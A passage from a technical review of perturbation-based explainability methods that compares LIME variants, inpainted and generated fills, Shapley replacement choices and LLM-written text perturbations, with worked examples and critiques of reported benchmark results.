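Lindl and colleagues found both inpainting methods less stable than LIME. They explained each photograph ten times and measured how well the runs agreed on the ranking of the top ten segments, scoring complete agreement as 1. The averages were 0.89 for LIME, 0.85 for LILI and 0.72 for LIME-G, with masks widened by five pixels for LILI and LIME-G. Agarwal and Nguyen had found LIME-G more stable than LIME. The two experiments used different classifiers, segments, fills, sample sizes and measures, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. One plausible reason is that LIME did poorly in the earlier experiment because its grey fill pushed so many outputs close to zero.

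An explanation took about 4 seconds with LIME, 9 with LIME-G and 12 with LILI on a fast graphics processor. Lindl and colleagues preferred LaMa to diffusion models, which produce more realistic fills but take much longer.

### Why a linear surrogate struggles with generated fills

Lindl and colleagues suggest that LILI is less stable partly because its fill depends on the whole mask. The linear model described earlier, which adds up fixed multiples of the pixel values, shows the effect. With a fixed fill, its output is

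$$f(z) = \sum_j \bigl[z'_j\,a_j + (1 - z'_j)\,b_j\bigr]$$

where $a_j$ is the contribution of segment $j$'s original pixels and $b_j$ is the contribution of its fill. This is a linear function of the mask, so a linear surrogate can match it exactly. With an inpainter, $b_j$ becomes $b_j(z')$, which depends on the other segments too. In general, a linear surrogate can then no longer match even this model.

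Suppose a bird occupies two segments, its head and its body. The inpainter restores either segment if the other is visible and paints background only when both are hidden. A classifier gives "bird" a score of 0.9 when the image contains a whole bird and 0.1 when it doesn't.

| Head | Body | Picture after inpainting | Output | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | whole bird | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | whole bird, body repainted | 0.9 | 0.7 |
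| 0 | 1 | whole bird, head repainted | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | background | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With equal weights, each half gets a coefficient of 0.4, and R-squared is 0.67. The coefficients wrongly imply that hiding the head alone would lower the score by 0.4. A classifier whose score really did fall by 0.4 for each missing half would get the same coefficients. The explanation therefore describes the classifier and the inpainter together, and a user can't separate their effects.

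The mismatch also makes the coefficients vary more between runs, because whatever the surrogate cannot fit adds random error. Widening makes this worse, because hiding one segment then also alters its neighbours.

Lindl and colleagues point out that the dependence can be useful, because an object spread over two segments disappears only when the inpainter replaces both. Fixed fills don't interact with each other, but a network's output can still depend on the combination of holes, as in the jigsaw-puzzle example.

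### Distorting segments instead of replacing them

In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) tried to make the samples more realistic without an inpainter. They blurred a segment, added noise to it or changed its contrast instead of removing it, since real photographs often have such flaws. They also tried replacing the distance in the proximity kernel with MS-SSIM, which estimates how similar two pictures look to a person.

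Kleinlein and colleagues first tested the general idea on artificial points that form two crescents, where they could sample from the true data distribution. As their samples became more like the real data, the surrogate's coefficients moved closer to those of a surrogate fitted to real points from the same area. They concede that this may seem somewhat trivial, but it illustrates what realistic sampling is meant to achieve.

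For photographs, they made distorted copies of 25 images and checked whether a vision transformer's explanations stayed the same between each image and its copies. With MS-SSIM, the explanations were closer together on average for every type of distortion. However, their measure adds up squared differences without adjusting for the size of the coefficients, so a method can score well by producing small ones. A light blur would tend to produce small coefficients, because it leaves the content of a segment visible and barely changes the output.

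### Inpainting whole animals in drone photographs

Inpainting can also test a model without a surrogate. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, studied a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They used Stable Diffusion to replace every detected seal in 44 photographs with ice or water. The detector then found no seals in 36 of the photographs, which suggests that it relies more on the animals than on the surrounding ice.

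The researchers also tried to replace the seals with boats. Only 20 of the 44 edits produced a convincing boat, and the detector still reported a seal in half of those. When the researchers pasted the original seals onto 15 new kinds of background, such as deserts and offices, the detector missed them in only 42 of 660 pictures. An ecologist can use such results to improve the detector, for example by adding photographs of boats to the training data.

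However, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues did not repeat the removals with a flat fill, so the study doesn't show how much the realism contributed. In one case, the detector found nothing after one edit but reported a seal with a confidence of 0.45 after another that looked similar. They had also tried LaMa, but its fills often looked unrealistic or incomplete. LILI's good FID on ImageNet may therefore not carry over to other kinds of photographs.

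Their method is also too slow for LIME. Even with simple rectangular masks, one removal took about three seconds, so 1,000 perturbed samples would take around 50 minutes.

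## Redrawing the whole image: POMELO

Inpainting replaces the hidden segments and leaves the others mostly unchanged. POMELO instead uses a generative model to redraw the entire image without masks, so every segment may change a little or a lot. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) designed POMELO for features that spread over many segments. If a person's hair covers 12 segments, a coin-flip mask hides all of it only once in 4,096 samples. A generative model trained on faces can turn all the hair from blond to brown in one step, and change anything that usually goes with hair color.

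### Two ways to redraw a face

POMELO's faster generator is a normalizing flow, a network built from reversible steps. In one direction, it turns a portrait into an equally long list of numbers $z$, and its training makes the numbers for real portraits follow a bell curve. In the other direction, it turns such a list into a face. To vary a portrait, POMELO mixes its list with a random one, $z^*$, and converts the result back into an image:

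$$\tilde{z}_k = (1 - \lambda_k)\,z_k + \lambda_k\,z^*_k$$

Ademi and colleagues draw each mixing factor $\lambda_k$ from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so on average the new list is halfway between the original and a random one.

The slower generator is a diffusion model, which learns to make images by removing noise a little at a time. POMELO uses a kind that can follow fixed rules in both directions, so 50 steps turn the portrait into noise and 50 steps back recover it almost exactly. Adding fresh noise on the way back produces a different but related face. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the amount of added noise, and the researchers chose 0.4.

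Both generators have to learn from the black-box model's training data or from similar data. Ordinary LIME for images needs only the model, so POMELO is harder to use on a commercial model whose training data are secret.

### A score for each segment

Since every segment changes to some degree, a list of ones and zeros no longer describes a sample. POMELO gives each segment $i$ a score between 0 and 1 instead:

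$$r_i = 1 - \frac{D(x_i, \tilde{x}_i)}{\max_v D(x_i, v)}$$

Here $x_i$ contains the segment's original pixels, $\tilde{x}_i$ contains the same pixels in the new image, and $D$ adds up the absolute differences between them. The denominator is the largest difference that any pixel values $v$ could produce. An unchanged segment scores 1.

Suppose a segment has three grey pixels with values 200, 180 and 220, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the generator darkens each by 30. The total difference is 90. Turning all three pixels black would give the largest possible difference, 600, so the score is 1 − 90/600 = 0.85.

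The surrogate then uses these scores where LIME uses the mask. Take a portrait with only two segments, hair and background:

| Image | Hair score | Background score | Probability of "blond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Variation A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Variation B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A surrogate with a constant of −0.1 and coefficients of 1 for the hair and 0 for the background fits all three rows exactly. The hair's coefficient means the probability falls by 0.1 whenever the hair's score falls by 0.1. It doesn't predict what happens if the hair disappears. That would require a score of 0, where every pixel has changed as far as it can, and no realistic portrait comes close.

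The score also measures changes in pixels, which are only a rough guide to changes in content. Different lighting can lower it as much as a different hair colour. The score also depends on the original brightness. Darkening three pixels by 30 gives 0.85 in the pale segment above but 0.77 in a mid-grey one, because mid-grey pixels have less room to change.

### Matching the data, diversity and locality

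Ademi and colleagues set three requirements for a generator. Its images should match the data distribution, vary enough to produce different outputs from the classifier, and stay close to the original image so that the explanation still concerns the prediction for that image.

These aims conflict. A generator that always returned the original portrait would match the data and be perfectly local, but the surrogate would have no changes to learn from. More diversity usually requires larger changes, which reduce locality. Diversity can also conflict with matching the data. If the real images vary in only one or two ways, varying the samples in other ways takes them outside the data distribution.

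The balance depends mainly on the generator, because the proximity kernel does little to enforce locality. The kernel has a width of 0.25 and uses the cosine similarity between whole images. By the LIME software's formula, a variation with a similarity of 0.9 still has a weight of 0.92. Ademi and colleagues chose the generators' settings by hand after looking at sample images, because a systematic search would have taken too much computing time.

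### How close the samples are to real portraits

The researchers tested POMELO on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They trained a ResNet18, a small convolutional network, to sort the portraits into five hair classes: blond, black, grey, brown and bald. The network was right 91% of the time. Each explanation used 800 samples. The paper gives the number of segments as 65 in the main text and 35 in an appendix.

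To measure how well the samples matched the data, they passed 20 samples per portrait through a ResNet18 trained on CelebA and recorded the values just before its final layer. They then calculated the Mahalanobis distance between these values and those of 30,000 training portraits. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training portraits vary little.

| Images | Distance from the data |
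|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 398 |
| Real portraits not used in training | 413 |
| Diffusion | 415 |
| Segments inpainted by diffusion | 418 |
| Segments in their mean colour | 423 |
| Blurred segments | 496 |
| Grey segments | 611 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 640 |
| Black segments | 717 |
| Pure noise | 1,388 |

A portrait with black segments is further from the data than a photograph of a truck. But the mean-colour fill, the default in LIME's image software, scores only 10 points above real portraits and 5 above inpainting. The table therefore supports the objection to black and grey fills much more than an objection to LIME in its usual form.

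The mean colour may do so well because it removes little. With 65 segments, each covers about 63 pixels, roughly an eight-by-eight square, and a patch of skin or hair that small is already nearly one colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that filling each segment with its mean colour hides less from a classifier than using a single colour for all segments, and that the difference grows as segments shrink. On larger photographs, Lindl and colleagues found a much clearer gap in realism between the mean colour and LILI's inpainting.

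The flow's images score lower than real portraits, but that doesn't mean they are more realistic. Mixing two random lists pulls the numbers towards their average, reducing their variance from 1 to 0.68 with the chosen settings. The resulting faces are probably more average than real ones, and more average faces score lower because the score measures distance from the centre of the data.

To assess diversity, Ademi and colleagues measured how evenly the classifier's predictions were spread over the five classes. The diffusion samples had the highest entropy, at 1.48. If they used natural logarithms, the maximum is 1.61, and a value of 1.48 means that on average at most about 42% of a portrait's variations keep the original hair colour. This gives the surrogate plenty of contrast but makes the samples somewhat less local. Mean-colour samples stayed close to the original but rarely changed the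 prediction.

Black segments did poorly on both counts and also pushed the classifier towards "black" hair, which is one of its possible answers.

### Overlap with human annotations, stability and running time

CelebA has a companion set in which people have marked the hair, eyes and other parts of each face. Ademi and colleagues compared the highlighted area of each explanation with the marked area. Their main measure was the Jaccard index of the two areas, averaged over many thresholds for what counts as highlighted. Explanations from the generators matched the annotations better than those from ordinary LIME, and those from the flow matched best. In the main text, Ademi and colleagues call precision, the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the marked area, a particular strength of the generators, but in an appendix they describe it as on a par with that of the other methods.

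The researchers point out that this comparison doesn't measure fidelity. It has the same weakness as MindfulLIME's comparison with radiologists' boxes. Another reason for caution is that the generator learned from portraits in which hair colour varies widely, so its samples draw attention to the hair regardless of what the classifier does.

To measure stability, they explained 80 portraits five times each and calculated how far each portrait's explanations were from their average. All methods were about 30 times as stable as random explanations. The mean-colour fill was the most stable, and black was the least. The mean-colour fill was about ten times as stable as the generators, and the blur was about three times as stable as the generators. Part of the mean colour's lead may come from the use of straight-line distance between explanations, which, like Kleinlein and colleagues' measure,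 favours methods that produce small coefficients.

On one graphics card, making 1,000 samples took about 2 seconds with LIME's fills, 5 with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model. The generators' time does not increase with the number of segments. A user can also apply several segmentations to the same set of images, because POMELO calculates the scores after making the images.

### Why deletion tests favour their own fill

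Ademi and colleagues tested fidelity with deletion and with its reverse, insertion, which starts from a fully filled picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. They ran both tests with five fills: black, grey, the segment's mean colour, a blur and inpainting. Each sampling method did best when the test used the same fill as the method.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier gives a portrait a probability of 0.9 for "black" hair. Covering the hair with black leaves the probability at 0.9, while covering it with grey lowers it to 0.1. LIME therefore gives the hair no weight with a black fill and the most weight with a grey fill. A deletion test then confirms whichever explanation used the same fill, because the test repeats the experiment that produced that explanation.

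Ademi and colleagues hesitate to draw conclusions from these tests and call for new ones. They do argue that inpainting is the most suitable fill because it preserves the relations between features. However, inpainting also produces the samples most like POMELO's own, so choosing it as the standard would favour their method.

The problem affects most claims that one explanation method is more faithful than another. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared the same few explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs under 40 versions of the deletion test. The versions combined five fills, four segment counts and two ResNet-50s trained differently. Removing the most important segments first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first produced 23. A researcher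 who tries several versions can often find one that ranks their preferred method first.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that even for a linear model, the best explanation under a deletion test depends on the fill. Take $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, with pixels $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 0.2, and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 0.9, so a good explanation should rank $x_2$ first. Adding the same amount of noise to each pixel instead changes the output twice as much through $x_1$, so $x_1$ should rank first. Both rankings describe the model correctly.

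In Picard and colleagues' experiments, the insertion test ranked the methods more consistently, but about 80% of its score came from pictures far from the data. Its consistency may therefore reflect how well an explanation moves the model's input out of that region.

Blücher and colleagues propose combining both orders of removal. Their measure subtracts the average probability when the most important segments are removed first from the average when the least important are removed first. If these averages are 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.4. A random ranking of segments scores about zero with any fill, because the order then makes no difference. Combining the orders reduced the number of different rankings of methods from 23 or 17 to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The rankings varied more when Picard and colleagues tried the measure with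 more methods and fills.

Generated fills have problems too. Picard and colleagues give the example of the classifier that recognizes wolves by snow. If a test removes the snow and an inpainter paints it back in from the surroundings, the prediction stays the same, and an explanation that correctly highlights the snow gets a bad score. Among the fills they examined, those that removed more information also moved the images further from the data. Their own fill, an image optimised so that the network's last layer receives only zeros, improves this trade-off, but making it requires access to the network's internals.

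A deletion result is stronger evidence when the test uses a different fill from the winning method, and strongest when it uses the losing method's fill. A win with the method's own fill mainly shows that the method can predict the effects of the kind of perturbation it already uses. LIME-G's lead over grey-fill LIME in a test with grey is evidence of the strongest kind, as is the lead of Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking.

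### Blond hair and blue eyes

POMELO can highlight parts of an image that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose that every blond person in the training data has blue eyes and nobody else does. The generator will then change hair and eyes together. Ademi and colleagues give this example and acknowledge that POMELO would highlight both areas. It would do so even if the classifier used only the hair.

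For example, suppose the probability of "blond" is $0.1 + 0.8\,r_{\text{hair}}$ and the two scores are equal in every sample. A surrogate with coefficients of 0.8 for the hair and 0 for the eyes fits perfectly, as does one with 0.4 for each. Ridge regression gives them equal coefficients because the penalty is smaller for the even split ($0.4^2 + 0.4^2 < 0.8^2$). If the scores sometimes differ, enough samples could in principle separate their effects. But the hair's score is only a rough measure of how the hair colour changed, so the eyes' score can still help the surrogate predict the output, and the eyes will still receive credit.

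Ademi and colleagues regard this as useful for debugging, since the explanation reveals an accidental link in the data. But a user who sees the eyes highlighted can't tell whether the classifier relies on them. To find out, the user would need a picture of a blond person with brown eyes, which the data distribution never produces.

### The case for unrealistic inputs

Researchers have mostly debated this using Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added. With two features, it equals the feature's coefficient in a LIME surrogate that weights all masks equally. Both methods require choosing a replacement for a removed feature.

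Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for drawing the replacement independently of the features that remain, even if the combination never occurs. Their example has two features that are always equal and a model that uses only one of them. In terms of the portraits, half the people are blond with blue eyes, the other half have dark hair and brown eyes, and the model outputs 1 for blond hair and 0 otherwise. For a blond person, the average outputs are:

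| Features kept | Realistic replacement | Independent replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hair | 1 | 1 |
| Eyes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With realistic replacements, keeping the blue eyes guarantees blond hair. Adding the eyes therefore raises the output by 0.5 if the hair hasn't been kept and by 0 if it has, so the eyes get a Shapley value of 0.25. The hair also gets 0.25. With independent replacements, the eyes get 0 and the hair gets 0.5, which matches how the model works.

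Janzing and colleagues justify this with the theory of causality. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever caused the features in the outside world. To learn the effect of one input, an experimenter should change it and leave the others as they were. Realistic sampling lets the other inputs change too, which mixes their effects with the effect of the input being studied.

They also tested both approaches on linear models, where independent replacement came closer to the correct values. However, they defined the correct value as the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is what independent replacement gives for a linear model. The tests therefore illustrate their definition of importance but don't show that it is the right one.

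### The case for realistic inputs

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object that independent replacement tests a model on inputs where nothing has controlled its behaviour. They trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further to respond less when only the person's sex changed. The retrained network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the people, presumably because it could infer sex from other features. The importance of sex fell to zero in explanations that used independent replacements, but the two networks' explanations stayed similar when the replacements were realistic.

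The zero is correct in a narrow sense, since changing only the entry for sex no longer affected the output. But an auditor who saw it might wrongly conclude that the network treated men and women alike.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues created 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the rest, the first five features were switched to the other value. A model learned to detect these outliers without error, so a correct explanation should rank the five switched features highest. With independent replacements, a quarter of the explanations got this wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Realistic replacements led to far fewer errors. Independent replacement mixes values near 0 with values near 1, which creates new outliers, and the model's outputs for these obscure which features made the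 original point an outlier.

The researchers here define the correct answer by how they generated the data, just as Janzing and colleagues defined theirs by the model's formula, so each test partly assumes the answer it supports. According to Frye and colleagues, as a model approaches perfect predictions, realistic Shapley values come to describe how well each feature predicts the true outcome. They confirmed this on survey data about drug use by training 1,024 models, one for every combination of ten features. The gains in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with its realistic Shapley value in a single fixed model.

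### What each answer is good for

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between realistic and independent replacements depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it still received credit with realistic replacements because it is correlated with waist size and the other inputs. It received none with independent replacements. Credit for an unused feature would mislead someone checking the model's formula, but it can help an auditor notice that the model has a substitute for a feature its developers left out.

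Chen and colleagues illustrate a question about the model with a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. Changing something the model ignores won't help. They set up to ten features per applicant to their average values, starting with the most important. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the ranking from independent replacements. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's independent Shapley value is exactly the change from setting it to the average. The test is circular in the same way as a deletion test with a matching fill, but it suits the applicant's question as long as the applicant can change one feature without changing the others.

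Their example of a question about the data is which genes affect the response to a leukaemia drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a group that varies together and ignore the rest. Realistic replacements spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist planning experiments wants to know about all the plausible candidates, including those the model ignored. Training a different linear model that spreads its weights over related genes worked about as well and took seconds, while the realistic Shapley values took six hours.

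Later work has not settled whether replacement should be independent or realistic. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, define explanations as requiring support from the data distribution, and find that many existing methods don't meet this definition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends independent replacement for debugging and realistic replacement for measuring how well features predict. Two of Janzing's co-authors have since criticised both approaches. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, argue that independent replacement is too sensitive to the model's behaviour outside the data, and that realistic replacement depends too much on the data distribution. Their alternative sets features independently but evaluates the model only where its outputs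 are meaningful.

Another option is to report both answers. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates the model's own use of a feature from the effect of that feature's links with other features. In the portrait example, subtracting the independent values from the realistic ones leaves 0.25 for the eyes and −0.25 for the hair. A user can then see that the eyes' credit comes entirely from their link with the hair.

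The case for independent inputs does not justify every unrealistic picture. The imagined data contains no blond people with brown eyes, but such people are an ordinary sight, unlike faces with grey holes. Applied strictly, Janzing and colleagues' argument calls for filling the holes with patches from other training images. When Blücher and colleagues tried this on photographs, the probability of the original class fell steeply because the patches conflicted with the rest of the picture. Diffusion inpainting preserved the probability best, though this may be partly because it restored the hidden object.

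A targeted edit can test a suspected link while avoiding both problems. Recolouring only the eyes in a set of blond portraits would show whether the classifier uses them, and the edited portraits would still look like photographs. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues did something similar when they pasted seals onto new backgrounds. But the user has to suspect the eyes first, and an explanation from POMELO could prompt that suspicion.

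## Deleted words and their replacements: LIME on text

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "The film is slow but never dull" a probability of 0.9 for "positive". LIME explains this score using copies with words deleted, such as "film but dull" and "The is slow never", which nobody would write. Deletion can also leave a normal sentence with a different meaning. Without "never", the review becomes "The film is slow but dull", and the classifier correctly lowers its score. The word "dull" is therefore part of a compliment in copies that keep "never", but a criticism in the others. Its coefficient averages over both uses, and making the samples more fluent would not by itself change that.

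In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much deleting words lowers the accuracy of classifiers built on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Deleting a single word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points on three datasets. On LIME's samples, which are missing about half their words on average, accuracy fell by 16 points for film reviews, 26 for sentence pairs and 18 for reading-comprehension questions. Part of this loss is expected, because some of the deleted words were needed to determine the answer.

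### Earlier replacements for deleted words

In 2020, Kim and colleagues proposed input marginalization, which removes one word at a time and tries BERT's suggestions in its place. It compares the output on the original text with an average over the suggestions:

$$\bar f_i = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w)$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, and $p$ is the probability that BERT gives to the replacement $w$. Pham and colleagues found that a word BERT can easily predict gets a weight near zero, however much the classifier relies on it. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the average is almost exactly the original output. Its weight stayed near zero when the researchers randomized the classifier's final layer. LILI's inpainter fails in the same way when it paints the hidden rose hips back in.

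Pham and colleagues also used BERT in LIME, keeping LIME's random masks but filling each gap with the most likely word according to BERT. On film reviews, the new explanations agreed slightly less with the words that people had marked as important, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.557, against 0.568 for standard LIME. They did slightly better in a remove-and-retrain test, which removes the 10%, 20% or 30% of words ranked highest by the explanations from every training text and trains new classifiers on the rest. The new classifiers' accuracy should fall further if the explanations rank the important words higher. Because these classifiers are different models from the original, the test measures how informative the words are in the data as much as which words the original classifier used.

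Other methods generate whole sentences. Lampridis, State and colleagues (2023) describe XSPELLS in *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars*. It explains a prediction with generated sentences close in meaning to the original, some with the same label and some with another. XPROAX represents each text as a point in a learned space, picks nearby points and turns them back into sentences. Cai, Zimek and colleagues (2024) object in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* that the generator is itself opaque, which makes the explanation less transparent. The objection applies at least as strongly to large language models.

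### Free paraphrase and controlled infilling

*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to write the perturbed samples, which can include words that the original text lacks. The black-box model's outputs guide the writing so that the samples cover every class involved. LLiMe also returns the edits that would most influence the prediction.

For the film review, it might produce "It takes its time, yet it holds your attention" and "A tedious movie that bored me". Both are good English, but neither contains a word of the original. If a surrogate recorded only which original words remain, the two samples would have the same row of zeros but outputs of perhaps 0.9 and 0.1. Adding the new words as features would let the surrogate distinguish the samples, but it still couldn't estimate the effect of "slow" or "never". Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue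 more generally in *LIME-LLM* that a free paraphrase changes grammar, tone and vocabulary together, so a linear model can't separate the effects of single words.

In LIME-LLM, the language model replaces only the masked words. Each explanation uses 20 different masks, with one text per mask, and every word with a 1 in the mask must stay unchanged. Ten texts use "neutral infill", with replacements intended to keep the predicted label. The other ten use "boundary infill", with replacements intended to push the prediction towards another label. For boundary infill, the prompt forbids synonyms for important masked words, because a language model tends to replace "terrible" with "poor" when it should use "great".

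Four such samples for the film review might look like this:

| Infill | Masked words | New text | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | film | The story is slow but never dull | 0.9 |
| Neutral | slow | The film is long but never dull | 0.9 |
| Boundary | never | The film is slow but mostly dull | 0.1 |
| Boundary | never, dull | The film is slow but also pointless | 0.1 |

A surrogate with a coefficient of 0.8 for "never" and zero for the other words fits these outputs exactly. So does one with −0.8 each for "film" and "slow" and zero for the rest, which makes no sense as an explanation. More samples would rule out the second surrogate, but 20 samples are few. The film reviews in Pham and colleagues' tests average about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a surrogate for a typical review has about as many coefficients as samples. The penalty on large coefficients then largely determines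 which surrogate LIME chooses.

### The test on 150 texts

Mihaila and colleagues explained BERT-based classifiers on 50 texts from each of three datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews, HateXplain contains social-media posts that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, and CoLA contains sentences that are grammatically acceptable or not. The researchers used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, left out the normal posts and the acceptable sentences, and balanced the positive and negative reviews. They generated LIME-LLM's samples with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

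They scored each explanation by how well it agreed with the words marked as important. ROC-AUC is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5. Precision is the share of top-ranked words that are marked, and PR-AUC averages it as the list of top-ranked words gets longer. PR-AUC depends more than ROC-AUC on the first few words, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of all words that are marked.

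Two of the comparison methods in the table are not versions of LIME. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from a blank input to the real one, which requires access to the model's internals. Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values by deleting groups of words.

| Method | SST-2, ROC | HateXplain, ROC | CoLA, ROC | SST-2, PR | HateXplain, PR | CoLA, PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
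| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 | 0.366 | 0.234 | 0.210 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.415 | 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 | 0.483 | 0.491 | 0.402 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 | 0.299 | 0.312 | 0.261 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 | 0.425 | 0.485 | 0.457 |

LIME-LLM has the highest ROC-AUC on all three datasets, but its lead over Integrated Gradients on SST-2 is only 0.016, which could easily be chance with 50 reviews. Integrated Gradients has the highest PR-AUC on SST-2 and, narrowly, on HateXplain. Partition SHAP also has a higher PR-AUC than LIME-LLM on SST-2, although it deletes words as LIME does. Mihaila and colleagues attribute Integrated Gradients' lead to its tendency to pick out single words, whereas fluent replacements often change a whole phrase and spread the importance across it.

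Whether LIME-LLM outperforms Integrated Gradients also depends on which language model writes the samples. With GPT-4.1, LIME-LLM's ROC-AUC was 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, below Integrated Gradients on both. With Gemini 3 Flash, it was 0.682 and 0.659, above Integrated Gradients on both.

LLiMe's result on HateXplain is nearly uninformative because it rests on only seven posts. LLiMe gave no valid explanation for the other 86%, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. For the 150 texts, LLiMe made 3,550 calls to a language model and took 11 hours, whereas LIME-LLM made 150 calls and took 58 minutes.

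LIME-LLM also has its own proximity kernel. The weight of a sample is the average of two similarities to the original, one based on shared words and one on meaning, which a separate language model estimates. Mihaila and colleagues write that this hybrid consistently improves fidelity, but their own ROC-AUC scores don't bear that out:

| Kernel | CoLA | SST-2 | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.622 | 0.655 | 0.611 |
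| Meaning | 0.587 | 0.697 | 0.599 |
| Hybrid | 0.598 | 0.681 | 0.626 |

The hybrid wins only on HateXplain. It has the best average of the three, by less than 0.01.

### Why LIME scored below chance

Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM improves on LIME's ROC-AUC by 34% to 135%, and they explain LIME's low score on CoLA by saying that broken sentences provide "no signal". But a method with no signal would rank the words at random and score about 0.5. LIME scored 0.255 on CoLA and 0.336 on HateXplain, each with an uncertainty of at most 0.003 across 30 runs with different random seeds. Because these scores are consistently well below 0.5, LIME's rankings must contain a good deal of information. Reversing them would give scores of 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's.

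The most likely cause is that LIME explained the wrong class. By default, its text explainer explains class 1, whichever class the model predicted. In the CoLA data in Hugging Face's *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*, class 1 means acceptable, but the test contained only unacceptable sentences. In Hugging Face's version of HateXplain, 0 is hate speech, 1 is normal and 2 is offensive, and the test left out the normal posts. With the default setting, LIME would have listed the words that make a post look normal, and a slur would have come last.

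SST-2 fits the same account. Class 1 is "positive" there, and half of the reviews were negative. If LIME's ranking scores $a$ when it explains the right class, it scores $1-a$ when it explains the opposite one, and the average over a balanced test is

$$\frac{a + (1-a)}{2} = 0.5$$

whatever $a$ is. LIME's score was 0.510. Pham and colleagues' figures also suggest that LIME can do better than chance on such reviews. In their test, 48% of the words it highlighted were ones that people had marked, and people had marked about 37% of all words.

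This is an inference from default settings, since Mihaila and colleagues don't state which class they had LIME explain. There is another possible explanation for CoLA. In "The cats sleeps", an annotator would probably mark the verb, but deleting it leaves "The cats", which is even less of a sentence. The verb could therefore get a negative weight for "unacceptable" even if the settings were correct. That wouldn't work for HateXplain, where deleting a slur should make a post look less hateful. Partition SHAP's scores are also evidence against broken text as the cause, because it deletes words too and stayed above 0.5 on every dataset.

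The kernel width is another reason to doubt the baseline. Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default as 0.75, but that is the default for the tabular version, and the text version uses 25. With a width of 0.75 in the text version, a copy missing one word out of twenty would have a weight of only about 0.003. Until someone reruns LIME with the predicted class and the correct width, the reported gains over it are little evidence about deleted words. LLiMe's scores, all below 0.5, need the same check. The comparisons with Integrated Gradients and Partition SHAP don't depend on LIME's settings.

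### The language model's own judgement

LIME-LLM uses what Mihaila and colleagues call "intelligent masking", which preferentially masks words with "high prior attribution", such as strong sentiment words, so that the language model has enough room to change the label. They don't say where the prior attribution comes from. One prompt yields all 20 samples, and Claude's replies averaged 1,806 tokens, or 90 per sample, far more than a short sentence needs. The language model therefore probably writes out the masks as well, based on its own estimate of which words matter.

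Suppose every infill works as intended, so the ten neutral texts score 0.9 and the ten boundary texts 0.1. The surrogate receives only the masks, so it must in effect predict from them which instruction the language model was following. If a word is masked in eight boundary texts and two neutral ones, the mean output is 0.74 with the word kept and 0.26 with it masked, a difference of 0.48. That difference comes entirely from which words the language model masked in each text. Two classifiers that give the 20 texts these scores would get the same explanation, even if one relied on "never" and the other on "dull".

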